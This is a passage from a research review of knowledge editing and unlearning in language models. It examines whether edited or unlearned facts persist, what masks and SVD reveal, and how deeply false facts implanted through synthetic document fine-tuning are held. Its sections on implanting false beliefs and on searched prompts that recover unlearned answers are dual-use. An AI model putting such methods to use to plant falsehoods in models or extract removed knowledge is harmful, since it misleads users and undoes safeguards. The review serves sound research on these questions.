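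The training set-ups may have differed too. Kawakami and colleagues say they used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning for the invented people, but don't mention LoRA for the celebrities. That could matter a great deal, because which weights they trained had a large effect elsewhere in their study. With gradient ascent, the general score fell from 75.1% to 71.1% when they trained the language model together with the part that connects it to images, but to 48.8% when they trained the language model alone. Chew and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their smaller gap is more trustworthy.

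Neither experiment shows why pretrained facts last longer. They probably appeared more often in training, in more varied wording and alongside more related facts, and any of these could make them harder to remove. To separate these causes, researchers could teach two models the same invented facts with the same number of repetitions, one model during pretraining and the other during fine-tuning, and then try to remove the facts from both.

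Success at removing fine-tuned facts is weak evidence that a method would work on what a model learned in pretraining. Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed use fine-tuned facts. This objection concerns how the facts got into the model, so it doesn't apply to the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues invented, which their models learned while being trained from scratch. But those biographies lack the connections of real knowledge, since nothing else in the training text depended on where an invented person worked. If such connections help protect a fact, the 20-point gap in that study would not include their effect on the difference between common and rare facts in an ordinary model.

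## Whether the original fact survives an edit

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may answer "Paris" because the edit destroyed the link to Seattle, or because the link is still there and something stronger outweighs it. Original answers can come back, as they did in 38% of Ma and colleagues' conversations with an edited model. A returning answer can come from the weights, the wording of the prompt or the method used to bring it back. The main experiments only partly distinguish these sources, so they don't fully support some researchers' conclusion that edits suppress facts without replacing them.

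ROME's formula gives some reason to expect survival, because the edited matrix is the old matrix plus a correction. For a question with key $k$, the edited layer produces

$$\hat Wk = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*),$$

where $\alpha(k)$ is the fraction of the change that the question triggers. At the exact key $k_*$, this fraction is 1 and the new value fully replaces the old one. If different wording leaves $Wk$ almost the same but lowers $\alpha$ to 0.6, the layer produces a mixture of 60% new value and 40% old. The layers that ROME doesn't edit may also still supply the old answer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that facts from pretraining are spread over several layers, while an edited fact is concentrated in the edited one.

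### Reversing many edits with one mask

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether original answers return when some of the weights in an edited matrix are set to zero. They did this with a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the matrix. The other weights keep their edited values, so the mask never restores an original weight.

They made 3,000 separate ROME edits and trained a single mask on all the resulting matrices. The training objective favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's output close to the unedited model's. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits of other facts from the same ten relations. If every edit depended on its own set of weights, a mask fitted to other edits should have little effect on these. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, masked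 one of the edited layers and tested the mask on a second batch of 1,000 edits.

| Edit | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer preferred, training facts | Original answer preferred, unseen facts | Top prediction restored, unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
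| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask restored the original answer in about 75–90% of cases, depending on the relation. On ten relations that the training had not included, it did so in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2.

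"Preferred" means only that the original answer was more probable than the new one, and both can be very improbable. On average, the unedited Llama 3.2 gave the original answers a probability of 0.000025, and the edited model gave the new ones 0.0002. These low figures may come from faulty measurement, but if they are right, the models would almost never produce these answers. The last column is a stricter test because the most probable next token has to match the unedited model's, though that token need not state the fact.

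Removing a tenth of a layer could also damage the model generally. On ordinary text, GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity was 17.80 before editing, 44.51 after a ROME edit and 25.68 with the mask, so the mask repaired much of the harm ROME had done. These means must leave out the worst cases, because one edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, which alone would add almost 13,000 to an average over 1,700 edits. In Llama 3.2, ROME raised perplexity only slightly, from 9.46 to 9.59, and the mask raised it further to 10.14.

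### Whether the mask supplies the answer

A mask for this layer of GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, enough to store information about the training facts. It can't contain the original answer for a subject outside its training set, but it could contain a general preference, such as favouring "French" in questions about native languages. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask did almost equally well on training and unseen facts, which suggests that it had not memorised individual answers. In Qwen2.5, the ROME mask did 19 points worse on unseen facts, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training answers.

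Holmov and colleagues don't report how the unedited models scored on the same facts. Across all of CounterFact, the unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the original answer on about 78% of records. The mask's 82% could therefore be a nearly complete recovery. It could also be higher than the unedited model's score on these facts, which would mean the mask pushes the model towards true answers. Holmov and colleagues also don't report results for a random mask of the same size.

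Their most useful control, which involved no training, was to set to zero the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most. The original answer then overtook the new one in over 90% of cases in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. This is better evidence than the trained mask that the information remained in the model, because choosing weights by the size of their change uses no information about which answers are true. However, it required removing about three times as many weights and knowing their values before the edit.

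In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a way to reverse ROME edits that needs neither training nor the original weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered from largest to smallest, and deleted the largest few. ROME's change is a single component of this kind and is usually large, so the deletion tends to remove much of it. With up to 15 components removed, the next token matched the unedited model's in 94.5% of 310 edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% in both GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 62.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. These figures are slightly inflated because they use the number of components that worked best for each model on the same edits.

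Some matches counted as successful reversals even though the matching text didn't state the fact. For example, the unedited Llama 3 continued "Core 2 was created by" with "the same team that brought", so repeating those words counted as a success. A broader check compared the models' full next-token distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the unedited model fell from 11.57 to 0.22 in GPT-J and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5, so the method recovered most of the original behaviour in both, but less of it in Qwen2.5.

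The original answer could therefore usually be recovered from the edited weights alone, but that doesn't mean the edited model was still using it. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change (a cosine similarity of 0.98), so deleting that component was almost the same as subtracting the edit.

However, breaking an edit doesn't always bring the original fact back. In one example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit had changed an answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". When further fine-tuning removed the edit, the model answered "London". The paper reports that the model often falls back on a more common word of the same kind. The examples are few, but they suggest that an edit's failure alone doesn't explain why the original returns so often under the mask.

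### The claim that edits hijack attention

Holmov and colleagues make a stronger claim, that ROME and MEMIT work by "hijacking attention" and leave the stored fact intact. They measured how much the attention and MLP in each layer raised an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP added 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 for the original answer before editing. Attention in later layers then contributed much more than usual, while the later MLPs behaved roughly as before. The mask removed most of the increase in attention's contribution.

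But almost any successful ROME edit should produce this rise. ROME inserts the new value at the subject's last token, and attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so attention has to carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt for the model to output it there. More attention output in favour of the new answer therefore doesn't show that attention is blocking the old one. The measure also can't show whether the model attends more to the subject or attends as before to a much larger signal.

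They also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of the edits still worked, and without a random mask for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop depended on which weights were missing. Different edits should also share some structure because ROME uses the same matrix $C$ for every edit to a layer. One mask can therefore reverse many edits even if they share no mechanism for suppressing facts.

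### Prompts that contain the original answer

Changing the prompt, rather than the weights, is an easier way to test whether an edited model still uses the original fact. Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the original answer when certain text is added before the prompt. For that text, they used a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

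| Original answer returned, Llama 3 8B | After the summary | After the repetition | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary edits, because the test set contains only cases that had already reverted. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, did no better on its own set of such cases. The original fact returned after the summary in 60% of cases edited with ROME and 74% of those edited with MEMIT.

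To find what brings the original answer back after an edit, Xie and colleagues converted each attention head's output into word probabilities and picked out the heads, mostly in later layers, that gave the original answer a probability of at least about 10%. They then switched those heads off. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the original answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the original answer's probability fell by 16–25 percentage points and the new answer's rose by 3–14. The heads therefore help to cause the reversion, but they aren't the only cause, since the original answer remained more probable than the new one in all six combinations. Without a comparison with randomly chosen heads, it is unclear how much of the effect was specific to these.

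They also broke each head's output into directions and removed the 5% that did most to raise the original answer. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, this lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%, and removing 20% lowered it to 43.4%. When they converted the top 5% of directions in one head into words, the original answer was among the first five words in 64% of cases and the new answer in 5%. Some of that difference arises because they chose directions that favoured the original answer.

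The harder problem is that all three kinds of preceding text contain the original answer. A head that outputs "Microsoft" may be copying the word from the prompt, in which case its return is not evidence that the fact survived. Another of their results fits this explanation. At the subject's last token, where a model normally gathers information about the subject, the original answer ranked behind the new one throughout the earlier layers. A good control would repeat an unrelated company's name, such as "Google", before the prompt. If the model then answered "Google" as often as it had answered "Microsoft", copying alone could explain the reversion.

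#### The same test after unlearning

Xie and colleagues also applied their method to unlearning. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B to forget 50 targets and kept questions that the models then refused to answer. For each question, they searched for text they could add to the prompt to make the model give the original answer. This left 50 questions about 26 targets. Removing the top 5% of directions from the relevant heads lowered the original answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing 10% lowered it to 29.0%.

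The search might itself have supplied the answer, because it adjusts the string until the model produces a chosen output. With enough adjustment, it may produce an answer that the model never stored. Running the same search for false answers would show whether true ones are easier to produce.

### Text that only hints at the original answer

Park and colleagues' test set, CHED, largely avoids the copying problem because many of the sentences it places before the prompt leave out the original answer. For example, after an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, a sentence that mentions FIBA can make the model answer "basketball" again.

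Which word is used matters, at least in conversation. When the preceding text came from a user in a chat, MEMIT succeeded in 73.9% of cases after a linked word and 85.2% after a random one. Outside the chat format, the gap was about 2 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the linked word alone did as much harm as a whole sentence containing it.

An edited model can fail CHED even when it gives the new answer first, because the test covers 50 tokens of output and the original answer may turn up later. One edited model wrote that people in Colombia understand English, as the edit required, but failed because it then added that the official language is Spanish. When Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens, MEMIT's success after a linked word rose from 72.7% to 86.5%, which suggests that about half of the failures in the longer test came from text after the tenth token.

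A simpler explanation for "basketball" is that a sentence about FIBA makes basketball a likely topic, whoever the next sentence is about. The model might give the same answer for an athlete it had never heard of. The unedited model's scores show how strong this effect can be. Llama 3 had originally learned that Jordan played basketball, so the competing answer was "soccer" before the edit and "basketball" after it.

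| What the preceding sentence does | Unedited model gives the false answer | Edited model fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| No preceding sentence | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Mentions something linked to the competing answer | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| Names the competing answer | 40.1% | 53.6% |

When the preceding text named the false answer, the unedited model gave that answer 39 percentage points more often, although no edit had put it there. Naming the original answer made the edited model 45 points more likely to fail to give the new one. When the text used words linked to those answers instead, the increases were 12 and 18 points. The comparison is rough because an edited model can also fail by giving neither answer, but the preceding text alone might account for most of the reversion. The rest could come from the original fact surviving the edit, or the new answer could be easier to override than a fact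 learned in training.

#### How far CoRE reduces the problem

After linked sentences, CoRE scores 10 points higher than MEMIT. Computing each edit in more varied contexts accounts for 7 of those points, and the penalty on differences between the model's internal states accounts for the other 3. CoRE scores about the same as MEMIT on neighbouring facts and general ability.

It only partly solves the problem. When the preceding sentence names the original answer, success rises from 46.4% to 55.4% in Llama 3 and from 50.5% to 63.0% in Mistral 7B. EMMET, another editing method, reached 78.0% on this test in Llama 3, but its edits broke the model, lowering the model's average score on general ability from 49.9 to 7.4.

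Other methods do much better than MEMIT without aiming specifically at context. In a later evaluation in *SUIT*, the success rate after words linked to the original answer was 70.4% for MEMIT, 87.9% for AlphaEdit and 91.2% for SUIT, the paper's own method. AlphaEdit's score is compatible with its 73% reversion rate in Xie and colleagues' test, because they chose cases that had already reverted and put the original answer in the prompt. The higher scores don't show that a method erased more of the original fact, since a new answer that holds up in more contexts would also raise them.

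### Whether strongly held facts return more often

No study seems to have tested whether an original answer is more likely to return if the model held it strongly before the edit. Holmov and colleagues divided their results by relation, but relations differ in much more than how strongly the model holds their facts. Xie and colleagues edited only facts that the model had answered correctly, without grading how well it knew them, and Park and colleagues did not sort their facts by strength. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* comes closest. It observes that fine-tuning tends to erase edits whose answers are uncommon words, but this is based on a few examples and concerns the new answer rather than the original.

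The mask experiment could provide a first test of whether strongly held facts are more likely to survive an edit. The test would compare the unedited model's probability for each original answer with whether the mask brought that answer back. It would have to leave out facts for which the unedited model didn't already prefer the original answer to the false replacement, because including them would make strongly held facts appear to survive better even if strength made no difference.

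## Whether an inserted fact is held like a learned one

An edited model may never return to its original answer, yet still not use the new one the way it uses facts learned in training. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 350°F can repeat the figure, use it in a recipe, keep to it when a user objects and point out when a text gets it wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested inserted facts in these ways in *Believe It or Not*, and called what they were measuring "belief depth". Facts inserted with the editing method AlphaEdit did badly on all the tests. Fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents often made an inserted fact behave much like a learned one, but less so when the fact was very implausible.

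### Three ways to insert a fact

Slocum and colleagues inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four groups by plausibility.

| Group | Example of an inserted fact |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS countries in 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
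| Subtle errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

One of the egregious errors is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Each fact came with a longer description of a world in which it is true. The description for the cake fact included using frozen butter and adding vinegar to the batter.

The simplest of the three methods was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the team used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, the team split the description into single claims and made an edit for each. In the third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that present the fact as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The team then used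 LoRA to fine-tune Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, so Llama was trained on about 20 million tokens about a single fact and its background.

AlphaEdit was not designed for this task and works best on short statements such as "The capital of France is Paris", because the key it computes at the subject's last token also reflects all the words before it. Adding enough context to connect the claims made the keys noisier, but without that context the model had difficulty linking them. Slocum and colleagues also tried several differently worded edits for each claim, but adding more did not consistently help, so having too few edits is unlikely to explain AlphaEdit's poor results. The comparison is still better evidence about inserting a whole story than about replacing one word with another.

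### Using the fact in other tasks

A model that holds the cake fact should use it even when nobody asks for a baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which the fact could affect because hotter ovens might wear out sooner. They had Claude judge whether each response fitted the inserted fact or the original one, and left out unclear cases.

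Models given the inserted facts through a system prompt or document training generally used them in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. The edited models rarely used them. With the total held at 40,000 documents, training on more kinds of document greatly improved scores on indirect tasks but hardly changed the answers to direct questions.

The judge can't always tell whether a model used a fact or merely mentioned it. Another inserted fact claims that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. Asked to estimate the tuition revenue of degrees that combine finance and psychology, the document-trained model cited the invented research and estimated \$66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the invented effect but estimated \$23 million, almost the same as the estimate from the edited model, which didn't mention it. All three models mainly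 multiplied guesses for the number of programmes, the number of students and the fees, so it isn't clear that the inserted fact affected any of the estimates.

Document training also makes a model bring up the new topic too often. Mixing in web pages and starting each invented document with a special tag reduced this, but the models still mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model. These extra mentions could explain some of their apparent success on indirect tasks.

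### Holding the fact under challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways and published full examples for a fact about a 2022 vote in Kansas. Voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the inserted version it passed by 52% to 48%.

One challenge was to tell the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models gave the real result. Another challenge was to show the model an answer containing the inserted fact, attribute that answer to a different model, and ask what was wrong with it. The document-trained model objected to a detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model correctly answered that 59% had voted against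 it.

The other facts mostly followed this pattern. Telling a model to distrust its training lowered the scores only slightly when document training had inserted the fact, but substantially when a system prompt had. The larger drop is unsurprising, because a system prompt, like any in-context edit, leaves the original fact in the weights.

In the last of these tests, Claude argued against the inserted fact over four turns. The document-trained model kept its answer about Kansas, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was problematic. However, Claude gave the two models different arguments. It suggested to the prompted model that the true outcome might have been different. It argued to the document-trained model that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law so quickly, and never mentioned that voters had rejected the amendment. A narrow majority is still a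 majority, so a model that had learned of a real 52–48 result should also have kept its answer.

Egregiously false facts were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The cake fact was more stable in a test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. In one example, the model recalled that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F, so it had evidently retained the original temperature. Across six inserted facts, allowing up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

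Evidence changed the models' answers much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the document-trained models gave the inserted answer far less often. A search that returned the false account also moved the original model away from facts it had learned in training, to a comparable degree for most types of fact. This suggests that neither inserted nor learned facts are very stable when a model reads an authoritative source that contradicts them. Of the challenge tests, this one is the most useful for comparing the two, because it tests both in a similar way. The debate test would have been similarly informative if Claude had also argued against true facts.

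### Whether the model represents the fact as true

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal states, using 200 true and false statements about unrelated things, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each inserted fact. For the cake, the insertion passed only if the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

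Most facts passed this test, except the most blatantly false ones, whether they were inserted by document training or by a system prompt. Passing shows only that the model's current state resembles its state when it processes true statements. It doesn't show that the weights contain the new fact, because facts inserted by a system prompt also pass, and a system prompt doesn't change the weights.

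A harder test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones. The team added 20 topics the model had not been trained on. They trained a new probe on statements about 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each topic. This tested whether a single direction in the model's internal states separated false facts from true ones, even when both came from the same kind of training. The probe detected most of the inserted falsehoods, including egregious ones such as the cake fact. The exceptions were facts inserted with documents: all the false events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier ones.

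The probe may have detected the style of the invented documents, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model represented the detected facts as false. The documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or expected something is. A probe trained on 59 topics might also miss a difference that a better one would find, so the undetected facts may still be distinguishable from learned ones.

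### Plausibility and the strength of the original fact

A fact's plausibility to the model before training was a good predictor of success. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one option matching the true fact and one matching the false. The probability it assigned to the false option explained about 60% of the variation between the 24 facts on most of the later tests. The model's own rating of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

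With only two options, a low probability for the new answer means a high probability for the old one, so a model that gives 450°F a probability of 0.01 gives 350°F 0.99. The result therefore fits two explanations equally well: strongly held facts resist change, or unlikely new answers are hard to insert, as Ge and colleagues' experiment with small edits suggested. To separate the two, researchers would have to test several false answers to the same question. If 400°F were much easier to insert than 900°F, the strength of the original fact could not explain the difference.

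The comparison also predicts the final score rather than how much training improved it. The original model already favoured many of the false claims about recent events, so those claims would have scored well even if training had done nothing. However, some separate evidence suggests that implausible facts need more training. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were enough for the more plausible facts, while egregious ones kept benefiting from more. For one egregious claim about programming, the score on open questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

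In several families of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, the larger models learned six inserted facts at least as well as the smaller ones. Larger models presumably hold the original facts more firmly, so this is weak evidence against the idea that firmly held facts are harder to replace. But larger models may also learn more from the same documents, which could hide any extra resistance to the change.

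The team began each document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. The warning made the model hold the egregious facts less strongly but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though the model could identify the documents as false when asked about them. Much smaller edits can also insert an answer that the training text denies.

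### Edits that ignore the word "not"

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods on negated questions. In one example, an edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not answer "English" after "is not".

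They also asked the edited models to judge whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The table gives the results for two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The first two score columns count only exact matches with the new answer. A high score is good on the ordinary prompt but bad on the negated one.

| Test set and method | New answer, ordinary prompt | New answer, negated prompt | New statement judged true |
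|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 86.0% | 63.4% | 31.2% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 82.4% | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| WikiCounterFact, AlphaEdit | 42.0% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| WikiCounterFact, MEMIT | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

Inserting a negative statement made surprisingly little difference. When Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert CounterFact statements of the form "is not English", the model still gave the answer that the edit denied on 79.6% of ordinary prompts.

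They suggest that edits work through shortcuts. On this view, an edit links "Darrieux" to "English" without representing how the two are related, so the model produces "English" whatever words come between them. They compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces a chosen output, without requiring the change to make sense.

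The way these methods work explains why negation is difficult for them. The model processes text from left to right, so the edited layers make the same change at "Darrieux" whether or not "not" follows. Any difference in the answer has to come from later processing. A method that searches for a value strong enough to produce "English" after one prompt does nothing to ensure that later processing can override that value.

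But the same constraint applies to a fact learned in training, since the model can't anticipate a later "not" there either. To show that the model handles edited facts worse, one would have to ask the unedited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and count how often it says "French". Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison. If the unedited model said "French" 60% of the time, an edited model that said "English" 63% of the time would be treating the inserted fact much like a learned one. The prompt also has no single right answer, and in ordinary writing "is not" often comes before an answer that readers might expect.

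The strongest version of the shortcut hypothesis doesn't fit all the results. On WikiCounterFact, AlphaEdit's new answer appeared on 42.0% of ordinary prompts but only 9.2% of negated ones, so the word "not" clearly made a difference. Edits also usually leave many facts about neighbouring subjects intact, so they don't make the model give the new answer to every question. A better test would ask about other relations for the same subject. If the edited model answered "English" when asked for Darrieux's profession, that would be hard to explain as poor handling of negation.

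### What the true-or-false scores measure

The true-or-false results avoid the problem of open-ended negated prompts, but their scoring may exaggerate the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false. Suppose that, out of 100 statements, 30 were judged true both times, 10 went from true to false, 20 went from false to true and 40 stayed false. The edited model would judge 50 of the 100 statements true, but the published score would be 20 out of 70, or 29%. This exclusion should matter less on CounterFact, where the new answers are false and the original model should rarely have judged them true.

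The size of the gap also depends on the model. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, Llama 3 8B judged 76.5% of the new statements true, while Qwen judged 31.2% true. Llama gave the new answer on 95.6% of ordinary prompts and Qwen on 86.0%, so a difference in ordinary success can't explain most of this. Liu and colleagues assume that judging a statement is about as hard as completing it, but they don't show how often either model accepts true statements about facts it learned in training, so Qwen might just be less likely to judge any statement true.

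A high true-or-false score wouldn't rule out shortcuts either. The model could judge any statement containing both "Darrieux" and "English" to be true just because it associates the two words. Asking it to judge "Danielle Darrieux taught English" would help distinguish that association from knowledge of her native language.

### Tests that make edits look better

Ordinary success scores are higher than the results of these tests partly because they are more lenient. CounterFact's usual score requires only that the new answer be more probable than the original. On WikiCounterFact, MEMIT's edits to Qwen met that standard in 90.1% of cases, but the model's output matched the new answer in only 58.0%. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.7% and 42.0%. On CounterFact itself, the difference for MEMIT was much smaller, at 98.0% and 93.4%, so the looser score doesn't inflate every result equally.

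Another practice that can inflate scores is teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer before it predicts the next one. If the answer is "British Broadcasting Corporation", the model has to predict "Broadcasting" after seeing "British", even if it would not have started with "British" on its own. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model predicts each one correctly 80% of the time when given the correct tokens before it. Its average token score is 80%, but it would write the whole answer correctly only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of the time.

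Tests may also cut off the output at the length of the expected answer. A model that wrote "English, although her native language was French" would then pass. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed both forms of help and let edited models write freely. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, some methods then did much worse, but others did not. Slocum and colleagues also judged complete responses in most of their tests, so AlphaEdit had neither form of help in those tests.

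### Combining an edited fact with another fact

Even when an edited model answers direct questions correctly, it may not be able to use the new fact in a chain of reasoning. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by making ROME edits to GPT-J. For example, after an edit that changes the world's tallest building from the Burj Khalifa to the Eiffel Tower, the model should answer "France" when asked which country contains the tallest building. The prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

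| Layer edited | New fact on its own, first step | Two-step question, first step edited | New fact on its own, second step | Two-step question, second step edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

For edits to the first step in layer 5, the model answered 92.5% of the first-step questions and 90.8% of the second-step questions correctly. It must therefore have answered both correctly in at least 83% of cases ($92.5 + 90.8 - 100 = 83.3$), but it answered only 28.3% of the combined questions correctly.

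He and colleagues explain part of this by the order in which the model looks up facts. It has to identify the tallest building in earlier layers before later layers can find that building's country. An edit to the first step therefore works better in an early layer, while an edit to the second step, such as moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain, works better in a later one. But edits in later layers carry over less well to reworded questions, possibly because the subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts are less alike there. Their average similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

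The new answer can also get in the way. After an edit to the first step, the model sometimes answered "Eiffel Tower" when it should have gone on to "France". In a separate count of correct answers, the unedited model got 121 two-step questions right and the model edited in layer 5 got 85. When He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the options, the edited model's count rose to 121 and the unedited model's to 125. This suggests that the edited model could often connect the new fact to the next one, but that the edit had made the intermediate answer too strong. (The counts don't match the accuracy figures in the table, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.)

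Putting the same edit into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from edits to the second step, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy for edits to the first step fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. On 100 CounterFact edits, the extra copies also lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 76.3% to 17.0% and made the model's writing much more repetitive.
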